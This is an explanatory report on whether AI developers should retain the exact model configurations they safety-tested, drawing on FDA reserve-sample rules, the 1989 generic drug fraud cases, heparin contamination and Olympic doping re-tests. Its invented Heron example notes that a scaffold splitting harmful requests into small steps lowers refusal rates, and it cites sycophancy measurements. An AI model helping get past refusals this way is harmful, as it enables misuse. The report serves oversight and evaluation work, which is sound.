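# Should AI Developers Keep the Exact Models They Safety-Tested? The Comparison with Pharmaceutical Reserve Samples

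## What is tested, what is released, and why keep a copy

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unsafe behaviour, such as helping a user who asks how to make a poison. They publish some of the results. Suppose that two years later an inspector wants to know whether a published result was true of the model the company sold. By then the company may have replaced that model several times. To check the result, the inspector would need the exact model that was tested.

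Drug regulators faced a similar problem when some manufacturers sent the laboratory the brand-name drug in place of their own. Because of this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required companies since 1990 to keep reserve samples from certain drug studies. A reserve sample is a portion of a tested or marketed drug set aside for later examination. Whether AI developers should do the same depends partly on what the sample would consist of, because an AI product has many parts, and most of them can change while the product's name stays the same.

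### The parts of a tested configuration

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns input into output. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) lists several types of weights: those from the first long round of training, those from intermediate checkpoints, and those of fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further for some purpose. A company can therefore hold many sets of weights that it might fairly call by one product name, so "the weights of the model" is ambiguous unless someone specifies the checkpoint.

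Users almost never interact with the weights alone. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions that come before anything the user types. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, so it can, for example, run a program, read the error message and try again. Sampling settings control how the model picks each next word. The best known, temperature, sets how random the choice is. Safeguards are the developer's measures against harmful use. A common one is the output classifier, a second model that checks each answer and blocks dangerous ones. Serving software runs the weights on hardware, sometimes in a compressed form that costs less to run.

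The test itself consists of tasks and a grader, which marks the answers and may be a person, a simple program or another language model. The tested configuration is everything that shaped the result, from the checkpoint to the grader.

An invented example shows how each part can change a score. A company sells a model called Heron. Its testers send Heron 200 requests for help breaking into computer networks. Heron refuses or its safeguards block 190 of them, and the company publishes a score of 95%. Each row below changes one part of that configuration and keeps the rest the same.

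| Part | Change | Refused or blocked, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The configuration behind the published result | 190 |
| Checkpoint | The developer trains Heron for three more weeks to improve its programming | 178 |
| System prompt | A business customer puts its own, shorter instructions in place of the developer's | 175 |
| Scaffold | Software breaks each request into small steps and sends them one at a time | 152 |
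| Sampling settings | The developer raises the temperature | 186 |
| Safeguards | The developer switches off the output classifier | 164 |
| Serving software | The developer moves to compressed weights | 187 |
| Test tasks | The testers reword the requests as if a security engineer had written them | 160 |
| Grader | A program that searches for "I can't help" takes over from a human reader | 197 |

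The product is called Heron in every row. Changing the tasks or the grader changes the score even though Heron itself stays the same. The keyword program gives the best score because it also counts answers as refusals when they open with an apology and then give the instructions.

### How far real scores move

The best-documented effects come from scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. At the second difficulty level, the same Claude Opus model from Anthropic scored 56% with the worst scaffold and 84% with the best. *SWE-Test* (2026) is more directly relevant to safety because it measures how well models find security flaws in software. The model Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of its tasks in a neutral scaffold and 16.7% in its vendor's own. That comparison covered only two models, so it doesn't support a general rule. Still, a developer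 that published the lower figure would have understated what customers could do with the model in the vendor's scaffold.

The differences are smaller, on average, in tests of behaviour. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), both directly and inside three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Averaged over models, two of the scaffolds changed the results by less than two percentage points. The third, which divides a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Individual models sometimes changed much more. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An inspector asks about one product, so a small average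 change offers little reassurance.

Gringras also found that the test's format could matter more than the scaffold. Scores on the same questions differed by about 5 to 20 points depending on whether the model chose from a list of answers or wrote its own. The two formats used different graders, so the gap reflects the whole measuring procedure and is not evidence that the models became more or less safe. When Gringras replaced the language-model grader with a keyword-based one, four of five exploratory findings changed, and some reversed.

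Evidence on prompts and sampling settings is mixed. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks using five prompting methods and found that the choice of method could materially change the models' rankings. The research organisation Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures on a set of 198 difficult science questions, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* does not treat this spread as a real effect of the settings, because scores varied about as much when the same setting was run repeatedly.

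Serving software is easy to overlook when the weights are correct, but it can change how a model performs. Epoch AI ran the same openly available models through different hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers short. In one case, the setting for how long to reason was not passed to the model properly, so the model performed about the same at low, medium and high effort. An inspector with a perfect copy of the weights could get misleading results from similar serving errors.

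### Generic drugs and bioequivalence studies

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug, usually made by a different manufacturer. It must have the same active ingredient in the same strength and be taken by the same route, but *How the FDA Ensures High-Quality Generic Drugs* notes that it may differ in features such as shape and storage requirements. Lynch explains in *Bioequivalence and Interchangeability of Generic Medications* that a company cannot simply buy the active chemical and press it into tablets; its experts must develop their own formulation.

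That leaves open whether the new tablet delivers the chemical to the body as the old one does, which a bioequivalence study tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines bioequivalence as the absence of a significant difference in the rate and extent to which the active ingredient becomes available where the drug acts. In the type of study the FDA describes, researchers measure how quickly the drug reaches the bloodstream of 24 to 36 healthy volunteers, and in what concentration. The applicant's own drug is the test article, and the approved drug it is compared with is the reference standard. The applicant often pays an outside laboratory, called a contract research organisation, to run the study.

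The study is valid only if the volunteers took the applicant's drug when the records show they did. Blood measurements alone cannot confirm this, because the two sets of measurements would also agree very well if the laboratory had given the volunteers the reference standard twice.

AI models are loosely comparable to drugs. Weights, like an active ingredient, can perform differently depending on what they are combined with. But testing uses up a tablet, so the reserve has to come from other tablets in the same batch, whereas a developer can copy weights exactly and as often as it likes. However, using a model may require a scaffold, while a tablet needs nothing similar.

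### Identity checks and re-tests

An inspector can use a stored item for an identity check or a re-test. In an identity check, the inspector examines whether the thing tested is what the developer said it was. In a re-test, the inspector repeats the original test on the stored item or runs a new one.

For Heron, an identity check would compare the stored checkpoint with the one on sale. The inspector can do this without running the model, by computing a hash of each file and checking whether the two match. A hash is a short value that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the file changes. The same method works for system prompts and scaffolds, which are text and code. However, a mismatch does not show how much the difference matters, since three weeks of further training and a single altered number both produce one. The check also depends on a reliable link between the sample and the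 test. If the developer picks out a checkpoint two years later and hands it over, a match shows that the company sold that checkpoint, but not that the testers ever saw it.

A re-test can show whether the published score was right, or whether newer methods find a danger that the old ones missed. It is much more demanding, since somebody has to get the model running again with the right settings. The results also vary by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a full rerun of one model in an identical configuration on 15 customer-service tasks, in which the average score rose from 0.733 (11 tasks) to 0.867 (13 tasks).

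Larger tests reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If Heron had an independent 95% chance of refusing each of its 200 requests, the number of refusals would fall between 184 and 196 in more than 95% of runs. A re-test with 187 refusals could therefore reflect a move to compressed weights, or just chance. If someone had kept a copy, an identity check on the serving software would settle the question immediately.

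Missing records can also make a re-test inconclusive. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science questions mentioned above. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in the test settings but could not say which ones, because scores are often reported without the prompt and temperature.

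A sample may be suitable for only one of the two uses, checking identity and re-testing. A published hash lets someone check a model's identity but not re-test it, while a checkpoint whose origin nobody can prove can be re-tested any number of times but may be the wrong model. It is therefore worth asking both whether an inspector could establish what a kept sample is and whether anyone could usefully test it again, whether the sample is a tablet, an athlete's urine or a model's weights.

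### What to keep, who holds it, and for how long

AI developers have three questions to answer, and the first is what to keep. "The model" is a poor answer because the term has no settled boundary. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions in academic papers, laws and technical standards and found the line between model and system unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, while a system adds other components, including an interface for input and output. Under that definition, a duty to keep the model would seem to leave out the scaffold and the output classifier. How much that matters depends on what the developer claimed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the claim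 is about the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of what is measured if the claim is about the product in use.

Official guidance so far mostly concerns records. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". *Best Practice* (2026), published later by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside testers more detailed advice. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its advice is to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the test code, all relevant settings and whether safeguards were on.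 An inspector could rebuild much of a test from these records, but the model version is only a name, and the developer usually keeps the weights it refers to.

The second question is who should hold the sample. The developer already has the weights and the machines to run them, but its claim is the one the inspector wants to check. The sample could instead be held in escrow, where an independent party keeps it and releases it only on agreed conditions. However, weights are valuable, and those of a model with dangerous abilities could cause harm if stolen. Each additional holder is another place someone could steal them from.

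The last question is how long to keep the copy. Two years would be enough for the inspector imagined at the start, but a re-test with better methods has to wait until someone invents them, and by then the software needed to run an old model may be harder to find. If the period ran from the date of the test, it could also end while customers are still using the model. Starting it on the day the company withdraws the model from sale would avoid this.

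## Generic drug fraud and the FDA's rule on bioequivalence samples

In 1984 the US Congress passed the Hatch–Waxman Act, which *Bioequivalence* (Carpenter and Tobbell, 2011) describes as a bargain. Makers of new drugs got longer patents, and generic companies got a faster approval process that relied on proof of bioequivalence. A lot of money could then depend on one small study. Bolar Pharmaceutical, a New York manufacturer, began selling a generic version of SmithKline's blood pressure drug Dyazide in August 1987. By the end of the year, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, Bolar had shipped more than 400 million capsules and taken in about $30 million, over 30% of its 1987 sales.

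Some drugs were also hard to copy. A company that feared its own capsules would fail could buy the brand-name drug, disguise it and send it to the laboratory instead. In 1989 one company admitted doing this, and the FDA found evidence that Bolar had done it too.

### The cases of 1989

Vitarine Pharmaceuticals won approval for its generic version of Dyazide in February 1988. The following year, its chief executive told Reuters that the company had put the brand-name drug in its own capsules and submitted them for testing, but said this had happened without his knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Admits Giving FDA Wrong Drug* quotes John Dingell, the congressman who led an investigation of generic drug approvals, as saying that SmithKline's product "was compared to itself". Dingell said he knew of four other cases in which Vitarine had passed off another company's drug as its own, though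 none of those products was then on sale.

PharmaKinetics Laboratories, a contract research organisation in Baltimore, had run the Dyazide studies for both Vitarine and Bolar. Citeline's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* reports that its chief scientist decided to check the Bolar samples on June 23, 1989, when he heard about Vitarine. According to the Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks Generic Substitution for Dyazide*, memos from that month described the contents of Bolar's test capsules as a darker yellow than other Bolar samples, but not as dark as Dyazide. The colour did not establish which drug the capsules contained, and Bolar denied disguising the drug. Confirmation that the samples were brand-name Dyazide came only in late October 1990.

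The clearest evidence came from nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for urinary tract infections. Bolar sold the only generic version of this form of the drug, which several other companies had tried and failed to copy. PharmaKinetics still had a sample from the lot it had tested for Bolar several years earlier. The Pink Sheet's *Bolar's Nitrofurantoin* reported in October 1989 that the FDA had found this sample "analytically indistinguishable" from the brand-name drug, Macrodantin. The sample differed substantially from the capsules Bolar was then selling, and it also differed from a sample Bolar had sent to the FDA while seeking approval.

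That last comparison is the most useful for deciding who should hold a sample. Bolar had apparently given the regulator its real product and the laboratory something else. An inspector who examined only the sample from Bolar would have found nothing wrong, because it matched what Bolar sold. The evidence of a switch was in the laboratory's storeroom, and no rule yet required the laboratory to keep it.

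Bolar disputed where the sample came from. When the FDA showed the company a photograph of a plain capsule, Bolar replied that its test capsules always carried its logo. Lawyers for PharmaKinetics answered that the laboratory's records described unmarked yellow capsules, and that Bolar often sent unmarked material. Bolar's president maintained that there was "no difference" between the drug in the study and the one on the market, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported. Chemical analysis could identify what was in the capsule, but the FDA needed the laboratory's records to show who had supplied it.

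PharmaKinetics had suspected a switch once before. In 1982 its staff refused to study four batches of tablets because they suspected that the tablets were really Mellaril, a psychiatric drug made by Sandoz. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*, the laboratory wrote to its customer, Bolar, which sent new tablets that looked legitimate, and the FDA eventually approved the product. The FDA didn't know about the laboratory's suspicion when it approved the drug. It found the letter in 1989, during its fraud investigation. An FDA spokesman said that the drug on sale was genuine.

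Bolar had innocent explanations for both of these other cases. It said that Sandoz tablets had fallen into a coating machine, which covered their logo, and were then mixed up with its own. For Dyazide, it had sent PharmaKinetics two lots, only one of which passed, and later told the laboratory that somebody had accidentally switched the lot numbers. Neither explanation is impossible, and such claims are hard to settle when nobody has carefully recorded which tablets came from where.

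On July 6, 1989, an FDA investigator asked Par Pharmaceutical to let him examine the sample from the bioequivalence study of its generic Maxzide, another blood pressure drug. An executive handed over a sample from current production instead. Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch* gives two theories about why. Dingell thought Par had probably used disguised brand-name drug in the study. The FDA suggested that the executive might have been hiding a missing ingredient, sodium bicarbonate. Tests on the substitute could not have shown which theory was right. The switch became known because another Par official saw it and the matter reached the board. Dingell doubted that a routine inspection would have found it.

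Par's records could not safely replace the sample. For one muscle relaxant, the batch record showed 50,000 tablets, but the raw materials were enough for only 25,000. For another product, someone had falsified the record to list an inactive ingredient that was never added. The investigator caught the first discrepancy by comparing two sets of records, a method that fails if both sets have been falsified to match.

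### Who picks the sample and who keeps it

The FDA issued an interim rule on bioequivalence samples in November 1990. The Pink Sheet's *Bioequivalence Samples Must Be Retained for at Least Five Years* traces the rule to a February 1988 FDA task force, which had recommended better ways to investigate treatment failures that might be caused by non-equivalent products. By the time the FDA issued the rule, deterring fraud was also an explicit aim, and the agency said it intended to examine reserve samples at random.

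The FDA published the final rule, *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993), after receiving 27 comments from manufacturers, trade associations, contract laboratories and others. Its main provisions are 21 CFR 320.38 and 320.63. Section 320.38 covers certain bioavailability studies, which measure how much of a drug reaches the body and how quickly. Section 320.63 applies the same retention requirements to bioequivalence studies for generic drugs. A separate regulation, 21 CFR 211.170, requires manufacturers to keep samples of the batches they make.

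The organisation that runs a bioequivalence study must keep the reserve samples, whether it is the drug company itself or a contract research organisation the company hires. If one laboratory gives the drug to the volunteers and another analyses their blood, the first must keep the samples because it handled the tablets. The reserve must include both the test article and the reference standard so that the FDA can compare them.

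The company sends the laboratory enough of each product for both the study and the reserve, and is not allowed to separate out the reserve beforehand. The laboratory selects the reserve at random from this supply, so that the tablets it stores represent the tablets it gives to volunteers.

Random selection matters because a company that chose its own reserve samples could hide a substitution. Suppose a company sends a laboratory 20 sealed bottles labelled as its own product, but 18 contain the brand-name drug and only two contain the company's real tablets. If the company could choose the two reserve bottles, it would choose the genuine ones, and a later inspection would find nothing suspicious. If the laboratory draws two bottles at random, 189 of the 190 possible pairs include at least one bottle of the brand-name drug.

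Several smaller provisions make this harder to evade. A company can't send the study doses in individual packs and all the reserves in a large bottle, because the laboratory would have no real choice about which to keep. If the laboratory needs a second shipment, it must take new reserves from it, even if the label gives the same batch number. In a blinded study, where labels hide which product is which, the company should supply a sealed code that the FDA can open if necessary.

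The laboratory must also keep the reserves in their original containers, because the FDA wants evidence of what the company delivered. It must label them with enough information to link them to the study, such as the product name, lot number and study number. If PharmaKinetics had been able to present Bolar's original bottle with such a label, there would have been much less to dispute.

Reserve samples must be stored under the conditions on the product's label, in an area that is separate from the testing area and open only to authorised staff. It doesn't have to be in a separate building. When the FDA takes a sample, the laboratory provides a written assurance that, to the best of the signatory's knowledge and belief, the sample came from the same supply as the drug in the study. The FDA added the words about knowledge and belief after a commenter pointed out that staff might have changed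 in the meantime and that a false statement could be a crime. It rejected a proposal that the drug company also sign, because the company had not picked the reserves and couldn't vouch for them.

Some companies argued that they should store the samples themselves because they had proper facilities, while many of the hospitals, clinics and universities that ran studies did not. The FDA accepted that storage might be a problem but rejected returning the samples to the company. A laboratory without space can instead pay an independent third party to store them, provided it tells the company where they are. One commenter wanted the company to recover its samples if a laboratory went out of business, since this would make them easier to find. Here too, the FDA required the laboratory to transfer them to an independent third party, such as a commercial storage firm or a university.

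These provisions follow the principle that a company with an interest in the result should not hold the only sample. However, a company that runs its own study may store its own reserves instead of using an independent facility, and the safeguards are then mostly internal. The FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) recommends that the in-house testing unit operate independently for this purpose, that it log who enters the storage area and why, and that a second staff member witness the random selection.

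This exception could matter more for AI than the main rule, because it is the one that fits a developer that tests its own models. Outside testing doesn't automatically solve the problem either. A drug laboratory receives the tablets and can set some aside, but an outside tester that uses a model over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's computers, has nothing to store. The tester would need the developer to deposit a copy, and would then need a way to confirm that the copy was the model it had tested.

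Under the rule, if the company or its laboratory refuses to hand over the samples or allow an inspection, the FDA may deny or withdraw approval of the drug. One commenter thought it unfair that a laboratory could put an application at risk without the company's knowledge. The FDA replied that the company would have a chance to respond before it acted, and advised companies to write the laboratory's duty into their contracts. The penalty gives companies a reason to choose a laboratory that will cooperate.

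### What an expired tablet can prove

The laboratory keeps the samples for at least five years after the FDA approves the drug, or after the study ends if the FDA doesn't approve it. Industry objected that many drugs would not last that long. Because the five years start at approval, commenters expected laboratories to store samples of a generic for six to eight years and samples of a new chemical for seven to twelve. By then a tablet might have lost strength or purity, so a test of its quality would be poor evidence of its condition on the day of the study.

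The FDA agreed that old samples deteriorate but said they could still serve their main purpose. A generic tablet usually differs from the brand-name one in its binders, fillers and lubricants, and some products contain a tracer ingredient that identifies them. A chemist can look for these differences after the expiry date, even if the active ingredient has partly broken down. If a reserve sample labelled as the generic contains the brand-name drug's inactive ingredients, somebody has probably substituted the brand-name drug for the generic.

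This is an identity check in the sense used earlier. FDA staff would mainly examine the samples chemically and physically, and photograph solid tablets and capsules to record their shape, colour and markings. The rule requires laboratories to keep enough of each product for the FDA to perform "five times all of the release tests", which are the quality tests that a batch must pass before the manufacturer sells it. The FDA said that it didn't intend to run those tests on the reserves. It referred to them so that every laboratory could work out how much to keep.

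The FDA said it would keep any leftover material in case it needed to check how the tablets dissolved or repeat the whole bioequivalence study, and that the required quantity was enough for this. One commenter warned that repeating a study with deteriorating material could be meaningless. This is a good objection to re-testing, and the FDA's answer about inactive ingredients doesn't address it. An old tablet may still show what the volunteers swallowed, even if it has deteriorated too much to be used to measure absorption again.

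The FDA chose such a long period partly because it did not inspect every applicant before approval, which is when its investigators would normally collect reserve samples. It gave priority to new chemicals, generic versions of the 200 most prescribed drugs, and drugs with a narrow gap between a useful dose and a harmful one. For other drugs, questions might arise only after the product was on sale. The FDA rejected a commenter's suggestion to keep samples for two years after the application or until approval, whichever came first, because no samples would have been left to examine in such cases.

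Starting the retention period at approval caused some trouble for laboratories, which don't necessarily know when the FDA approves a client's drug. The FDA told laboratories to require their clients to notify them. The period also doesn't depend on how long the drug stays on the market, so a company may still be selling a product years after the laboratory has disposed of the samples. An AI rule would need a different starting date wherever no regulator approves a model before release.

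### Industry's other objections and the cost

Many companies thought the required quantity was excessive. Some proposed two or three times the amount needed for release tests, by analogy with other FDA rules. One suggested that two unopened bottles of the reference standard, kept for three years, would be enough to identify it. Companies usually bought the reference standard on the open market, and two commenters said it could be very hard to find enough from a single lot. The FDA kept the five-times requirement, saying its experience testing such samples supported it.

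The FDA also refused to exclude injections, inhalers and other products that were awkward to store, though it was willing to discuss particular storage problems. It would not waive the requirement for expensive or scarce drugs, and told applicants to take the reserve into account when deciding how much to produce. For inhalers, one commenter proposed keeping 10 to 20 units, but the FDA asked for at least 50.

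Another commenter asked whether the reserve would include enough material for the company to check the FDA's results, and the FDA said it would not. A second set for the company would have meant storing more tablets, a problem that model weights would not raise.

The FDA put the cost of the rule at about $100,000 a year for an estimated 360 applications, or roughly $280 each. About $94,000 of this was for acquiring the drugs, based on the average retail prices of 16 commonly prescribed medicines. Storage came to about $2,800, assuming each sample took up half a square foot for five years. The estimate did not include the cost of staff to select the samples, control access to them and keep the records. It also came from the agency that wanted the rule. Lachman Consultants, a regulatory consultancy, later called the quantity of samples required a "sore subject" for companies and laboratories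 because of the cost and the storage.

The FDA's figures don't apply to AI. The largest item in its estimate is the cost of acquiring samples, and a developer pays nothing to acquire its own weights. The main expense would more likely be keeping the weights secure.

### Smaller samples, and missing ones

The FDA has since accepted much smaller reserves. Its *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2004) said that 300 tablets or capsules each of the test article and the reference standard would be enough. Its *Compliance Policy for the Quantity of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Samples* (2020) explained that newer test methods were more sensitive and destroyed less of the sample, so FDA chemists could identify a product from less material. RAPS's *FDA trims reserve testing quantity requirements* reported that, under the 2020 policy, the agency would generally take no action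 against anyone who kept 30 single-dose units of each product from each shipment, or three units of a multi-dose product such as a cream or an inhaler.

Counting by shipment limited the reduction. A study with five sites and two shipments to each would have needed 300 tablets of each product, the same as the 2004 maximum. The FDA replaced the policy in March 2024. For studies in people, it now asks for a total of 30 single-dose or three multi-dose units of each product across all sites, with at least one unit in its original container from every shipment. The shipment requirement can still push the total above 30. If the tablets in that five-site study came in bottles of ten, the laboratories would keep one unopened bottle from each of the ten shipments, or 100 tablets of each product. For laboratory-bench studies, the minimum applies to each batch.

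The legal text still requires the five-times quantity, but the FDA has said that it generally doesn't intend to enforce it against those who keep the smaller amount. The section of the 2024 guidance on quantities is final and took effect immediately, while the rest is a draft. AAM, a trade association for generic manufacturers, welcomed the change because it would reduce costs, RAPS reported. The FDA's purpose, to establish what the volunteers took, has not changed since 1990. A fixed technical quantity in an AI rule can likewise become outdated while the rule's purpose stays the same.

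The draft part of the guidance also changes how laboratories select the reserves. Under the procedure the FDA described in 1993, laboratories randomly chose what they needed for the study and stored the rest. Inspectors later found that some sites had too little left over, or had stored the remainder in several open bottles. Under the draft, sites should therefore set the reserves aside before they give anyone a dose, unless the whole supply comes in a single bottle. The draft also warns against using a company's randomisation software to choose which numbered containers to keep, because whoever packed the containers may know what is in them.

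Many laboratories don't keep the samples at all. The FDA's *Retention Samples* lists their absence among "the most common findings" of the agency's inspections of these studies, and the 2004 and 2024 guidances both call it a frequent finding. In many cases the laboratory has sent the reserves back to the drug company, which defeats the purpose of having the laboratory keep them. In others, the company or a packaging contractor has decided in advance which doses each volunteer will get, so the laboratory cannot choose reserves at random. Some doctors who run studies in their own clinics don't realise that the rule applies to them.

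The guidance gives no figure for how often this happens. A missing sample does not mean that anyone cheated, but it makes the rule's success harder to judge. The best evidence that reserve samples can expose fraud comes from samples of Bolar's nitrofurantoin and Dyazide, which PharmaKinetics kept before the rule existed. The 2024 guidance names no later fraud that reserve samples exposed. The rule may have deterred companies from cheating, which was one of its aims. But a company whose laboratory had returned the samples would also be harder to catch, and the FDA acknowledged in 1990 that it might lack the resources to collect and test many of them.

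Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, if a testing site keeps no reserve samples, the agency may exclude that site's results from its assessment. The study may then have too few volunteers to establish bioequivalence, and the company may have to run it again.

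## Stored samples tested again with better methods: heparin and Olympic doping tests

Inspectors use the samples from a bioequivalence study to find out which drug the volunteers took. Manufacturers must also keep samples of the batches they sell, so that if patients fall ill, the company or the FDA can check the stored sample for a defect. The manufacturer presumably missed that defect in its own tests, or it would not have sold the batch. Repeating those tests may not help, so a stored sample can become more useful once chemists have a better test.

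### The FDA's rule on batch samples

The rule on batches, 21 CFR 211.170, covers active ingredients as well as finished drugs. A manufacturer must keep a sample of each lot in each shipment of an active ingredient. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed to test whether the ingredient meets its specifications, not counting tests for sterility and fever-causing substances (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The manufacturer must keep it until one year after the expiry date of the last batch of the drug that contains the ingredient. It must keep a sample of a finished drug until one year after that batch's expiry date, which means four years for a batch with a three-year shelf life. Radioactive drugs have different retention periods, and companies need not keep samples of compressed medical gases.

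At least once a year, staff look for signs of deterioration in samples from a representative selection of batches, unless looking would damage the sample. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they must investigate any deterioration and keep the results with the drug's other stability data. The company must also keep its production records for at least a year after the batch expires, so an investigator who finds a defect can check how the company made that batch.

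The manufacturer holds all of this itself. That is easier to defend for batches on sale than for studies at outside laboratories, where the FDA refused to let drug companies take the samples back. A manufacturer has a strong reason to trace a fault to a supplier that sold it a bad ingredient, but much less reason to look hard for a fault of its own.

The yearly check can reveal a discoloured tablet but not a contaminant that looks like the drug. In 2008, the chemical tests also missed a contaminant of this kind.

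### How contaminated heparin passed its tests

Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and dialysis patients receive it while a machine filters their blood. In early 2008 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began investigating allergic-type reactions that had occurred in dialysis patients since November 2007. Most of these patients had received heparin made by Baxter Healthcare, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pharmaceutical Technology (2008) reported that the CDC had identified 152 adverse reactions. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* puts the number of deaths at 81, while *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* puts it at more than 100 in North America alone.

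The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically altered form of a common dietary supplement for joint pain. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) concludes that somebody probably added it deliberately for profit.

Laboratories had mainly tested heparin by measuring how well a sample prevented clotting compared with a known control. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that this method assumed a contaminated sample would be weaker. If a supplier replaces a fifth of the heparin with an inert powder, the potency drops by about a fifth and the sample fails. But this contaminant also prevents clotting. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, said that it mimicked heparin and so looked like heparin in standard tests, BioPharm International reported.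 Even a careful repeat of the clotting test would have passed the contaminated samples again.

*Oversulfated Chondroitin Sulfate is a major contaminant in Heparin associated with Adverse Clinical Events* (Guerrini, Beccati and colleagues, 2008) identified the contaminant. Chemists can detect it with nuclear magnetic resonance, in which they place a sample in a strong magnetic field and use radio waves to work out the structure of its molecules. The contaminant gives a signal that pure heparin does not. According to Szajek and colleagues, this method can detect the contaminant at levels as low as 0.25% by weight. A second method, which separates molecules largely by their electrical charge, can detect 0.1%.

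The organisation that sets US drug standards added new identity tests after three months. It later replaced the clotting test with one that measures heparin's effect on two clotting enzymes. It also had to simplify the magnetic resonance test, because few factory technicians could interpret the full results. In the simpler version, technicians look for five groups of signals that belong to heparin, and for signals in regions where pure heparin should have none.

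### What older heparin lots showed

The new methods let investigators work out when the contamination had started. In April 2008 Woodcock said it had been found in batches of the active ingredient made as early as 2006, which did not reach the world market until 2007. BioPharm International's *Heparin Contamination More Widespread than First Thought* (2008) reported that the FDA now believed the contamination had begun earlier than it first thought, and had reached at least 11 countries. Some of the older material may have been unsold stock, not formal reserve samples, but investigators could test it only because somebody still had it. The original test records would not have helped, because the clotting test could not distinguish the contaminant from heparin.

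A clearer example of a re-test came in October 2010. Scientific Protein Laboratories, a supplier, did further tests on samples of heparin it had used to make an active ingredient and found traces of the contaminant. It warned its customer B. Braun, which recalled seven lots of heparin solution made in 2008. BioPharma-Reporter's *B. Braun recalls heparin after OSCS detected* (2010) appeared on October 28, three days before the lots were due to expire. B. Braun said it had received no reports of harm from them. If the supplier had discarded the samples after two years, it might never have found the problem. The warning still came too late for patients who had already received the drug.

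The stage of production that samples come from also matters. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* compared raw and finished heparin and found that somebody had introduced the contaminants in the first steps of preparation. A sample of the finished drug can show that it is contaminated, but investigators need earlier material to find where the contamination began. Similarly, an AI model's final weights may reveal a dangerous behaviour it has learned, while checkpoints saved during training could show when the behaviour appeared.

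Stored heparin can also mislead. Researchers in Brazil found that the contaminant made up about 5% of the mass of heparin at their own hospital, yet none of the patients who received it had the typical reactions. The contaminant in these samples no longer triggered the chemical process behind the reactions. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* suggests that it may have changed in transport or on the shelf. A laboratory that tested only for the harmful effect might have wrongly concluded that the heparin had always been safe. Model weights don't decay in this way as long as the file stays intact.

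### Olympic samples from Beijing and London

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored doping samples from the Games for re-testing since Athens in 2004. The storage limit was originally eight years and is now ten. The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* explains that laboratories re-test samples when new information or better methods become available.

The IOC carried out about 4,800 tests at the Beijing Games in 2008. In December that year, Taipei Times (2008) reported that six athletes had tested positive. The IOC was then preparing to use a new blood test for CERA, a drug that boosts endurance by increasing the number of red blood cells. Re-tests of stored samples in 2009 caught five more athletes, including Rashid Ramzi, who had won the men's 1,500 metres.

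The larger gain came from steroids. The body breaks steroids down into metabolites, some of which remain in urine much longer than others. By testing for these long-lasting metabolites, a laboratory can detect a steroid that an athlete stopped taking well before the Games. Taipei Times (2015) reported that the IOC planned to use this method on the Beijing samples. The IOC selected 1,053 of them for re-analysis. By November 2017, according to the IOC (2017), its disciplinary commission had handled 65 cases from the Beijing re-tests, more than ten times the number of athletes who had tested positive by the end of 2008.

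Laboratories re-tested 2,727 samples from the London 2012 Olympics. The International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 73 doping violations, after which the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 64 of the violations. The agency, an independent body that has run the Olympic anti-doping programme since 2018, credits the long-term metabolite method with detecting most of them. That method was not available when laboratories first tested the samples.

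That is about one violation for every 37 samples, but it doesn't measure how common doping was at the Games, because the IOC and the agency chose samples from sports, countries and athletes they considered risky. They also used intelligence from investigations, including the one into organised doping in Russia. An AI inspector with a limited budget could choose models the same way, and would need to be just as careful about generalising from the results.

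### Better tests and the length of storage

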